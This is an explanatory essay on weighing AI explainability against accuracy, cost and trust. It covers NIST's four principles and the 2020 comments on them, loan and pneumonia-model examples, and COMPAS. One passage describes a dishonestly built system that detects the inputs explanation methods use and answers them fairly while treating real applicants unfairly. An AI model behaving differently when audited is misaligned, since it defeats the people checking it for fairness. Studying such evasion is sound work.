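# Whether explainability should be weighed against accuracy, cost and performance in building trust in AI

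## What explainability, accuracy, cost and trust mean here

Explainability is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to provide reasons or evidence for its outputs, or for how it works, that the intended audience can understand. It matters most in machine learning, where programs derive their own rules from examples and those rules are often too complex for anyone to follow. Lists of the qualities that make AI trustworthy commonly include explainability, accuracy, reliability, privacy and fairness.

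People disagree about how much public trust depends on explainability. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reasoned that a system's failure to give its rationale can affect users' trust, and that suspicions of bias may slow society's adoption of the technology. Omaar and Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, had objected, in response to a draft, that explainability matters less to adoption than cost and performance, or at least not necessarily more.

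A loan application can illustrate these terms. A woman earns $42,000 a year, has $4,000 in savings and missed a debt payment last year. She applies to a bank for a loan, a computer model estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank turns her down.

### Four explanations of one refusal

The bank might use an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to read and follow. Suppose it is a short decision tree that approves anyone who earns at least $45,000, approves people who earn less only if they have $10,000 in savings and no missed payment in two years, and refuses everyone else. The applicant can trace her path through the tree to see why the bank refused her, how she could qualify, and whether the bank applied its rule correctly, so she doesn't need a separate explanation.

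A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Here the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method constructs afterward. Many such methods repeatedly make small changes to the application and record how the score moves. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are one common way of dividing the score among the inputs. The applicant might learn that her income counted most against her, the missed payment somewhat less and her savings hardly at all. She would still not know how much income would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the similar example of a refused mortgage, where "credit score too low" explains the refusal but doesn't tell the applicant what to do next.

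The bank could also publish a general description of the system, including the data it learned from, the factors that weigh most across all applicants, and its error rate. A regulator could make good use of this. The applicant would learn that income matters to banks, which she probably already knew, but not why the bank rejected her application.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $3,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in Europe. Its definition holds all other variables constant and, ideally, finds the smallest change that would produce a different result. The bank can give this explanation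 without disclosing how its model works.

The advice is concrete, but an applicant may have several pieces of it to choose from. Cynthia Rudin objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an applicant needs the change that is easiest for her, and one applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt while another would rather change jobs. An applicant may also read more into the advice than it contains. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning more. With a complex model, either assumption can be wrong, and she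 has no way to know. They propose a card that states the limits of the advice. On their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the recommendation is to have savings of 100 marks, and it holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. The advice also depends on the bank still using the same model when the applicant returns.

### Two kinds of accuracy

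Decision accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct. Explanation accuracy, also called fidelity or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes the way the system reached its output. Phillips and colleagues separate the two because an explanation can be true or false whether or not the decision is correct.

Suppose the bank's black box predicts repayment correctly for 95 of every 100 borrowers and relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. The post-hoc method uses a simplified picture of the model and, because income and postcode tend to go together, reports low income as the reason for a refusal. Decision accuracy is high and explanation accuracy is low, so the applicant tries to earn $3,000 more while her postcode still counts against her. The short decision tree can have accurate explanations and inaccurate decisions. The applicant can read in the tree exactly why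 the bank refused her, but the tree's decisions are still poor if many of the people it rejects would have repaid.

Lenders can't easily find out how many rejected applicants would have repaid, because those applicants never received the loan. Measures of decision accuracy in lending are therefore less reliable than they sound.

### Trust, reliance and when to withhold them

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system. Reported trust is the trust people express in a questionnaire. Reliance is whether they act on the system's output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with workload, time pressure and self-confidence affecting whether one leads to the other. A loan officer with forty files to review may follow a model's recommendations even if he doesn't trust it much.

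Experiments can measure reliance directly. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people decide whether they or an AI should estimate the price of a house. Compared with no explanation, counterfactual explanations that gave ranges of values made people choose the AI more often, while those that named a single set of values had no significant effect. The effect of giving ranges disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten facts about each house.

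It also matters whose trust is in question. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) observe in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that in credit scoring the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate that she does not deserve. Because the applicant cannot overrule the model, as the officer often can, her trust shows mainly in whether she applies and whether she accepts the decision.

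Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a system deserve trust, whether or not people trust it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, note that people often trust untrustworthy models, and that some people will not trust even the most trustworthy model. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See give examples of poorly calibrated trust that long predate the present wave of AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

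According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person can come to trust a system on good grounds by observing either how it reasons or how it behaves. Much of the debate over explainability is about whether a long record of correct results is enough by itself to justify trust.

More trust is not always better. Suppose the loan officer decides 100 applications with the model's advice, and the model is right on 80. Of the 20 it gets wrong, the officer would have got 12 right on his own. If he always follows the model, he gets those 12 wrong.

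- If he follows the model every time, 80 decisions are correct.
- If he relies on it only when it is right, and on himself otherwise, 80 + 12 = 92 are correct.

Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the officer overrules the model in six of those 12 cases and accepts its advice everywhere else, which gives 86 correct decisions. An explanation that persuaded him to follow the model every time would raise both his reported trust and his reliance, but reduce his correct decisions to 80. He would also make only 80 correct decisions if, in order to catch all 12 errors, he became so suspicious that he overruled the model in 12 cases where it was right.

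An officer who knows that the model is right four times in five, and trusts it exactly that much, still has no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. He needs trust that varies with the case. An explanation could help if it showed him which recommendations were doubtful, but the experiments so far are mostly discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that explanations make people follow advice more without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that questionnaire ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI at the right times.

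The figure of 92 is also a ceiling that we can identify only in hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives a loan officer identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by the outcome, the officer should have followed the advice once and rejected it once, though nobody could have told the two cases apart beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the officer relied on whichever judgment was more likely to be right, his own or the AI's.

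Their other example shows how an explanation can help when a person can use it to check the AI's answer. Someone who sorts images with 80% accuracy gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. If the person accepts the AI's correct answers and works alone on the rest, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%. Loan decisions rarely allow such checking, because no one yet knows whether the applicant will repay.

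### Four questions inside the word "trade-off"

The technical question is whether explainability lowers accuracy. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) formulate the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. Rudin argues that this is not the usual situation, because among the many models that perform about equally well on a task there is typically one that people can read. Crook and colleagues reply that finding such a model may take a great deal of time and expertise, and that in complex domains such as image recognition there may be none. If Rudin is right about loans, the bank can use the readable tree without giving up accuracy.

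If a bank cannot have both accuracy and explainability, the question is which one people would choose. Researchers sometimes study this with a conjoint survey, in which people choose between products that differ in several features, so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature. The answer may well depend on who is choosing, since a depositor whose money the bank lends out has reason to prefer accuracy, while an applicant who was refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation.

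What people would choose may differ from what affects their trust, which is a psychological question. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the only or main factor. This gives the critics some support, but the correlation cannot show how much the same people's trust would have risen with greater accuracy or a lower price.

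Then there is the question of resources: what explanations cost in money, time, secrecy and computing. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) counts seven kinds of cost:

- the work of designing explanations
- lost predictive accuracy
- the creation and storage of decision logs
- the exposure of trade secrets
- conflict with security and other policies
- reduced freedom to decide differently in future
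- slower innovation

Lost accuracy is on this list of costs, and the loss can be large. Banks have cited explainability as a reason for not adopting better-performing AI against money laundering, a field where, by one estimate, existing controls catch less than 1% of criminal transfers.

The loss of secrecy is harder to price. One explanation may reveal little about a bank's model, but Phillips and colleagues warn that many together could expose it. A bank that fully explained its fraud detector would also show fraudsters how to evade it. Computing costs come from storing the logs and from post-hoc methods that run the model many times to explain one refusal. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017) feared that requiring an explanation for every decision would make systems less efficient and favour "explainable but suboptimal outcomes", but they conceded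 that there was little data on what explanations cost.

### Uses of explanations other than trust

Weighing these costs against trust alone undervalues explanations, because one of their older uses is finding errors. For example, an image classifier may score well on tests while recognising wolves by the snow behind them, and a map of the pixels that influenced the result can expose this. Such an explanation should lower trust in the classifier. Visser and colleagues report this as one possible reason why studies of explanations and trust have conflicting results.

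Explanations also let people contest decisions. If the refused applicant hears that $3,000 more in income would have been enough, she may notice that the bank has recorded her salary wrongly. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* describes a 2017 US federal court case about a scoring system that ranked teachers in Houston. The court found that without access to the equations, source code and decision rules, the teachers could not check their scores and so could not exercise their right to due process.

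Accountability means that people other than the person affected can also scrutinize a decision. In 2020 a court in The Hague examined a Dutch government system that predicted social security fraud. Because the government did not explain the system's risk reports, individuals could not challenge them, and the court could not check whether the system discriminated.

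## NIST's four principles and the objections to its 2020 draft

NIST is the US government's measurement laboratory, and its guidance on AI is voluntary. On 18 August 2020 it published a first draft of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and invited comments until 15 October. NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists responses from more than fifty companies, trade bodies, campaign groups and individuals, including Bank of America, IBM and the credit bureau TransUnion. Several disputed that people need explanations to trust AI. NIST revised parts of the text before publishing the final version in September 2021.

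### The principles and their examples

The explanation principle requires a system to deliver or contain evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would still satisfy it.

The meaningful principle adds that the intended audience must understand the explanation. How much detail they need depends on who they are and why they want it. Phillips and colleagues cite a National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the words "Tornado Warning" are the whole explanation. This explanation omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing the warning, but it is enough for people who have to take shelter quickly. An engineer looking for a fault in a system would need a long account of its internal steps.

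The explanation accuracy principle requires explanations to accurately describe how the system works, but it allows different levels of detail. A neuroscience professor might give a colleague all the technical details of a new finding, an undergraduate the main points, and her own parents an even simpler account, without misleading any of them.

Meaningfulness and explanation accuracy conflict because a complete account of a complex system is hard to follow, and simplifying it leaves things out. Haga and Vickers, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, gave NIST the example of a regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone can read the weights, but if there are thousands of them, a perfectly accurate explanation may be useless to a person.

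NIST responded by allowing flexibility in how developers measure explanation accuracy. This is sensible, but it does not settle when a simplification becomes a falsehood. The bank that blamed low income instead of the postcode left out the reason itself, not just detail as the professor does. In *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, Burt and Hall (2020) of the law firm bnh.ai wrote that organizations feared spending years and millions of dollars on explanation methods that regulators would reject or that would turn out to be inaccurate. They asked NIST for ways to measure explanation accuracy. The final report surveys some, such as deleting the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and recording how far the system's score falls, but it does not set a minimum acceptable result.

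The knowledge limits principle is about when a system should decline to answer. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should reply that it cannot find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the classifier should reply that it cannot identify the species.

Declining to answer can make the remaining answers more accurate. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies the bird in 70 of 75 clear photographs but in only 10 of 25 blurry ones. If it declines to identify the blurry birds, the share of its answers that are correct rises from 80% to about 93%. Phillips and colleagues expect this principle to increase trust by preventing misleading or dangerous outputs. Their argument is based on reliability as much as on explanation.

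In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) of MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government, doubted that the knowledge limits principle was practical. He pointed out that a classifier trained only on birds has no concept of "not a bird" and will identify a bird in any picture. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, thought the principle was perhaps the most important of the four, and listed several fields of research that could help systems recognise unfamiliar inputs. The two views are compatible, because the principle describes something users need, but in 2021 NIST itself knew of little work on building or testing systems that could meet it.

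### NIST's reasons for linking explanations to trust

NIST expected that the lack of a rationale for an AI system's decisions would affect trust, and that suspicions of bias would "slow societal acceptance". Its only argument for the first claim was that the effect "can be assumed" because there are calls for explainable systems. NIST was less cautious when it announced the draft, writing that people want machines to be able to explain their actions and asking "why else would we trust AI's decisions?"

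Calls for explanations from regulators, researchers, campaigners and others are thin support for the claim that explainability leads to trust, because they don't show what ordinary users do when a system gives no reasons. Hadjimichael asked NIST what empirical evidence there was for the claim. He noted that millions of people follow directions from map route planners every day without any explanation.

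The final version opens with a story instead. One author went with their father to see his oncologist, who described the cancer, went through the possible treatments and answered his questions. The father trusted the treatment because he understood the explanation. The authors also say that the doctor's bedside manner won him over, so the story cannot show how much of his trust came from the explanation. He also did not have to choose between this doctor and one who explained less but had better results.

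### The Center for Data Innovation's argument

The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, sent its objections on 15 October 2020, signed by Castro and Omaar. It accepted that explanations can reveal whether a model bases its decisions on reasonable criteria or on accidental patterns in its training data, but disputed that they are especially important to trust and adoption.

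The Center began by comparing two systems that predict whether it will rain today. One is right 9 times in 10 but gives no reasons, while the other is right 7 times in 10 and names the main factors it uses, such as air temperature, air pressure and wind speed. The Center argued that users might trust the second system less because it is wrong more often.

That is probably right for a gap this wide. Over 100 days, the system that gives reasons makes 30 mistakes. To do as well as the other system, a user would have to spot and reverse 20 of them without reversing any correct forecasts. A list of factors would not make that possible. The example is less helpful when accuracy is close, since many people might choose 89% accuracy with reasons over 90% without.

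A forecaster that is "right 9 times in 10" can also be a bad one. If it rains on 10 days out of 100, a system that always predicts a dry day is right 90 times but is useless to anyone who wants to know when it will rain. Another system predicts rain on all 10 wet days and wrongly predicts it on 30 dry ones. It is right only 70 times, but a builder whose work rain would ruin has good reason to prefer it. Even a brief account of how each system worked would make the difference obvious.

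The Center also claimed that trust is only one influence on adoption, and that consumers generally care more about price and quality. People do buy products they know little about, and a system nobody can afford will not spread, however well its outputs are explained. But the Center's source for this is a 2018 report that Castro co-wrote on whether privacy regulation increases internet use. Many of the people NIST had in mind also don't buy the AI themselves. A bank chooses a credit model on price and performance, while a loan applicant can at most choose the bank and probably never learns which model it uses.

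The Center cited its own survey to show that buyers care little about ethics. Only 19% of Americans agreed that they would pay more for a smart toaster (one that a mobile app can control) certified as "ethical by design". The question did not mention explanations. A respondent could want reasons for a bank's automated decisions but see no point in paying extra for a certified toaster, which makes few decisions that anyone would want to appeal. The result also doesn't show which of two equally priced products people would choose.

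The Center also said that consumers may claim to value ethical design but behave differently, and that behaviour is the more objective measure of trust. The principle is sound, but the survey recorded what people said they would do, so it is not evidence of how they behave.

The Center then turned to cars, observing that few drivers understand electronic ignition, fuel injection or anti-lock brakes and that they simply trust these systems to work. This does show that the person relying on a machine need not understand it. But drivers have reasons for that trust, because carmakers must meet safety standards, independent organizations crash-test new models, and regulators can demand recalls. Mechanics and accident investigators can also find out why a particular set of brakes failed, so the driver's trust rests partly on explanations that other people can get. The 2020 draft had allowed for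 explanations to people other than the user. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), the draft's examples included a detailed explanation given to a safety regulator evaluating a self-driving car.

The Center's only experimental evidence was a 2019 study by Papenmeier and colleagues of software that detects offensive tweets. Users generally trusted the software more when it was more accurate, and explanations sometimes reduced their trust. They distrusted an inaccurate classifier whatever explanation came with it, and the Center inferred from this that adversaries might find it hard to mislead users of highly accurate systems with false explanations. That doesn't follow, because users' distrust of an inaccurate system doesn't show whether they would notice a false explanation from an accurate one.

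The final NIST report describes how such a deception could work. Some post-hoc methods explain a system by feeding it slightly altered inputs. A dishonest developer can build a system that recognises these inputs and answers them fairly, while still treating real applicants unfairly. The system could be highly accurate while doing this.

The Center attached 13 line edits. The main ones asked NIST to:

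- say that a missing explanation lowers trust only in some cases
- add decision accuracy to the properties that characterize trust in AI
- state that explainability is not necessarily as important to adoption as cost or performance
- set out the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and its implications
- drop the Fair Credit Reporting Act as an example of a law that requires reasons
- confine the report to explainability and leave accountability out of it

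The Center's last request concerned knowledge limits. It said developers cannot foresee every harmful use of an algorithm, because harm in consumer finance differs from harm in healthcare, so responsibility should lie with whoever deploys it. That is a fair point about harm, but the apple and the blurry bird are matters of reliability, which a developer can test without knowing who will use the classifier.

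In its covering letter, the Center also asked NIST to acknowledge how little data there was on whether explanations affect trust and adoption. This was its best request, and the same lack of data limited the Center's own claims.

### What other commenters wanted

Google (2020) agreed that explainability can be important in building public trust, but thought the draft assumed every AI system needed explaining. It wanted explanations in proportion to risk. A system that reviews loan applications might need to meet all four principles. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it, and may not care why the app suggested it.

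Google's example of a trade-off was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the numbers that determine its output. Google argued that people could not understand an explanation that correctly reflected how all the weights interacted, and that computing one for each output would be infeasible. A much simpler model would be easier to explain but significantly less accurate at many tasks.

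The argument works against a literal reading of explanation accuracy, but less well against the principle as NIST explained it, since the neuroscience professor doesn't recite the firing of every neuron. Google did establish that explanations of very large models have to be simplifications, and that somebody has to check whether they are true. It proposed other ways of informing people, including outside investigation after a system has caused harm and model cards, which are short documents describing a system's design, limits and proper uses.

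Besides the risks to trade secrets and security, Google warned that detailed explanations could reveal sensitive personal data. Google had a commercial interest in saying so, but Burt and Hall, who argued for explanations, similarly warned that attackers can use them to copy a model or extract confidential data from it.

Microsoft (2020) placed more weight on understanding. It called making AI systems understandable "fundamental to transparency", and transparency a foundation of responsible AI. It wanted NIST to start by asking who needs to understand a system and why. It noted that "user" in the draft could mean the person who uses AI to make a decision or the person the decision affects. Microsoft valued explanations partly because they help people decide how much to trust a system, which could mean trusting it less. Explanations can also uncover faults, such as a lending model's use of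 zip codes as a stand-in for race.

Microsoft's idea of transparency included information about performance, such as accuracy benchmarks. On that view, transparency and accuracy conflict less in the Center's rain example than they seem to. Users can prefer the forecaster that is right 9 times in 10 only if they know its record, either from keeping count themselves or from published measurements.

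The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a civil-liberties group in Washington, wanted NIST to demand more. It argued that governments should meet the highest standard of explainability for their automated decisions, whether or not the law requires it. It noted that the constitutional right to due process requires an explanation when such a decision affects someone's benefits. The Center for Data Innovation's argument from price and quality hardly applies here, because people on benefits can't switch to another provider with a better algorithm.

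CDT also thought that people trust AI too readily, because automated decisions have a "veneer of objectivity" that makes people less critical of them than of the same decisions made by a human. If so, explanations are needed to reduce trust in systems that do not deserve it. One of CDT's examples was a hiring tool that looks for traits it found in its training data. The tool may process every application correctly without assessing whether anyone can do the job. CDT wanted explanations to show employers and job seekers whether a tool is fit for its purpose. It also asked NIST to discuss openly how to weigh clarity against accuracy in an explanation.

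Two business groups shared Google's concern about scope. The Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2020), which represents technology companies, said that reliability and engineering controls sometimes do more for safety and trust than explanations. It added that people may tune out explanations that are too long, and that an explanation can give false confidence because even a wrong decision can be explained. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) suggested that the market could often decide whether customers want explanations, but it made an exception for decisions that significantly affect someone's life, such as those about employment.

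### What NIST changed

ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* preserves the draft's introduction and its short statements of the principles, and several commenters quoted other lines. The table compares the draft with the final text.

| Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 | Commenters who had objected |
|---|---|---|
| Systems give evidence or reasons "for all outputs" | A system gives or contains them "for outputs and/or processes" | Google |
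| No explicit exemption for systems that need no explanation | "not all AI systems may require explanations" | Google, ITI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| Explanations understandable to "individual users" | Understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" | Center for Data Innovation, Hadjimichael, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| An output is the result of a query | An output can also be an action, such as a self-driving car's navigation | Future of Life Institute |
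| Five types of explanation, one of them for "societal acceptance" | A discussion of purposes and styles, without the five types | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Burt and Hall, Center for Data Innovation, Hadjimichael |
| "Many sources" discuss a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability | "Some sources" state one, and Rudin disagrees | Rudin (2020) |

Phillips and colleagues credit a public workshop as well as the written comments, so a change that matches a written request may have had another cause. The revision was also incomplete, because the final report's abstract still refers to explanations for "individual users" and to five categories of explanation, but neither appears in the principles or the discussion that follows.

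The most important change is the exemption for systems that their makers don't intend to be explainable and that don't have to be. NIST left it to others to decide which systems the principles cover, so it did not do the hard part of Google's proposal, which was working out how much explanation each level of risk calls for.

The removal of the "societal acceptance" category also matters because, according to Inside Global Tech, the draft had described explanations of this type as a way to generate trust and make people more comfortable with a system. An explanation can comfort people without being true or useful. The Chamber had complained that the category was vague and duplicated the others.

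The final report partly met the Center's request on accuracy. Its introduction names resiliency, reliability, bias and accountability as the other properties that characterize trust, as the draft did, but its executive summary has a longer list that includes accuracy. The Center's filing may not have prompted this, because a NIST plan of August 2019 had already put accuracy first among seven properties of trustworthy AI.

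The passage on trade-offs moved away from the position of the Center, which had asked NIST to explain the implications of the trade-off. Rudin had asked NIST to stop treating the trade-off as a given, and complained that the draft misrepresented her as saying people should avoid deep neural networks for high-stakes decisions. Her replacement sentence, that "it should not be assumed that interpretability must be sacrificed" for accuracy, appears almost word for word in the final report.

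NIST left the sentence on trust and missing explanations unchanged and did not add that the effect depends on the system's accuracy. It did not mention price. It kept the reference to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Burt and Hall had cited as one of the laws behind the notices lenders send to people they refuse. It also kept the knowledge limits principle but tightened it by changing "or" to "and", so that a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and with sufficient confidence.

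One deletion went against the Center's position, apparently by accident. The draft had said that the public often holds manufacturers and programmers responsible for meeting social goals, and that developers should therefore remember that "multiple attributes of an AI system can influence public perception". ITI and the Chamber objected that this put the burden on developers. The final version omits both sentences, which contained the introduction's clearest acknowledgment that trust depends on more than explanations. The executive summary makes the point more weakly, saying that many other factors influence trustworthiness.

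A new section on risk discusses some of the concerns about secrecy and security, as well as the effects of wrong explanations. For example, a face examiner may compare two photographs using software that highlights the useful parts of the face. An inaccurate explanation could lead the examiner to the wrong conclusion and, in court, contribute to a miscarriage of justice.

NIST kept its comparison with human beings despite objections from opposite directions. CDT thought people were a poor baseline because they often cannot account for their own decisions, and wanted a significantly higher standard for AI. The Chamber worried that NIST was setting a standard even humans fail to meet. According to the evidence in this part of NIST's report, as people become expert at a task, much of their thinking becomes automatic and harder to put into words, and having to explain it can interfere with their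 judgment. People are also generally poor at detecting lies when asked directly whether someone is lying, but can do better on indirect tests of their judgment. A hospital that makes an experienced doctor explain every decision may therefore lose some accuracy.

### The 2023 framework and later work

In 2021, after the comment period, NIST published a companion report on the psychology of explanation by David Broniatowski, who co-wrote the four principles. He drew on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember and reason with the gist of information as well as its exact details. Broniatowski argued that interpretability and explainability are separate requirements, and his analysis implies that different users need different outputs. That October, NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) discussed eight proposed characteristics of trustworthy AI as a step towards a general framework for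 managing risk.

NIST published that framework, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It is closer to the Center's view than the four principles were. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "explainable and interpretable." Validity and reliability, which include accuracy, are the basis for the other characteristics, so a system that gives clear explanations but unreliable answers is not trustworthy under the framework.

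NIST acknowledges in the framework that the characteristics can conflict. An organization may have to give up some predictive accuracy for interpretability, or some interpretability for privacy. NIST gives no formula for these choices and no general ranking of explainability against the other characteristics. It asks organizations to weigh the characteristics in context, along with costs, benefits and risks, and to be open about how they did so. The balance could reasonably differ between a film recommender and a parole system. NIST also distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which the 2020 commenters had often conflated. Transparency is about what happened in a system, explainability about how it reached a decision, and interpretability about what the decision means to the user.

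In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Among many other measures, it suggests that organizations apply explanation methods and document the results. One method is counterfactual prompting, in which a tester changes part of a request and observes how the answer changes. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan called for a research programme on interpretability, led by the defence research agency DARPA and involving NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan warned that developers often cannot explain why their most advanced models produce a particular output. It said this makes the models hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake, a concern that has little to do with consumer confidence.

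## Hospital and court risk scores: whether a readable model must be less accurate

NIST recorded a disagreement over whether interpretable models are less accurate but did not try to settle it. Medical researchers had faced the same question in the mid-1990s, when a multi-institution project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are black boxes, and the researchers decided not to use them on patients.

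### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one of the methods produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

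The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had picked up this pattern, the neural networks had too. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might link pregnancy with low risk. They chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. It had picked up the asthma pattern as well, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

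This choice reduced accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On another, the gap was about 0.02.

### A model made of curves

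Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of patients with a more flexible model that people could still read. Logistic regression gives each measurement a single weight, so the predicted risk has to rise or fall steadily with age. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a curve, so the risk can stay flat until 50 and climb steeply after 66. Their version also has terms for some pairs of features:

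log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features and can be shown as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

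A reader can follow a prediction by adding up its parts. About 11% of the 14,199 patients died, so the sum starts at roughly −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient is average in every other way, the total is −0.85, which converts to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%.

The new model showed the asthma pattern clearly, and a doctor could correct it by deleting one term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because such patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal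 rate as zero.

The table gives each model's AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths and for a second, much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
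| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The comparison doesn't include the 1990s neural networks, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them roughly level with the additive model. On these patients, the original project lost accuracy because it used logistic regression, and a better readable model could have recovered most of that loss.

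These scores also don't measure the main benefit of a readable model. The patients in the test data had received the same treatment as those in the training data, so rating asthmatics as low-risk raises a model's score. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC slightly but make the model safer. A high score on past records is therefore weak evidence that a model will lead to good admission decisions.

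A readable model can still be hard to check in full. A doctor can look through 56 terms in an afternoon, but the readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues show only those that matter most for a given patient. For one patient with a 93% risk of returning, the top terms included 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. That explains the prediction well, but another rule like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the remaining terms.

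### COMPAS and its simple rivals

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. The company that sells it, now called equivant, keeps the formula secret.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with those of online survey respondents who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. COMPAS was no more accurate than the respondents. A linear formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS.

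Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* describes a model that is simpler still. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced three rules, which apply in order:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
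3. If the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms in the Broward data.

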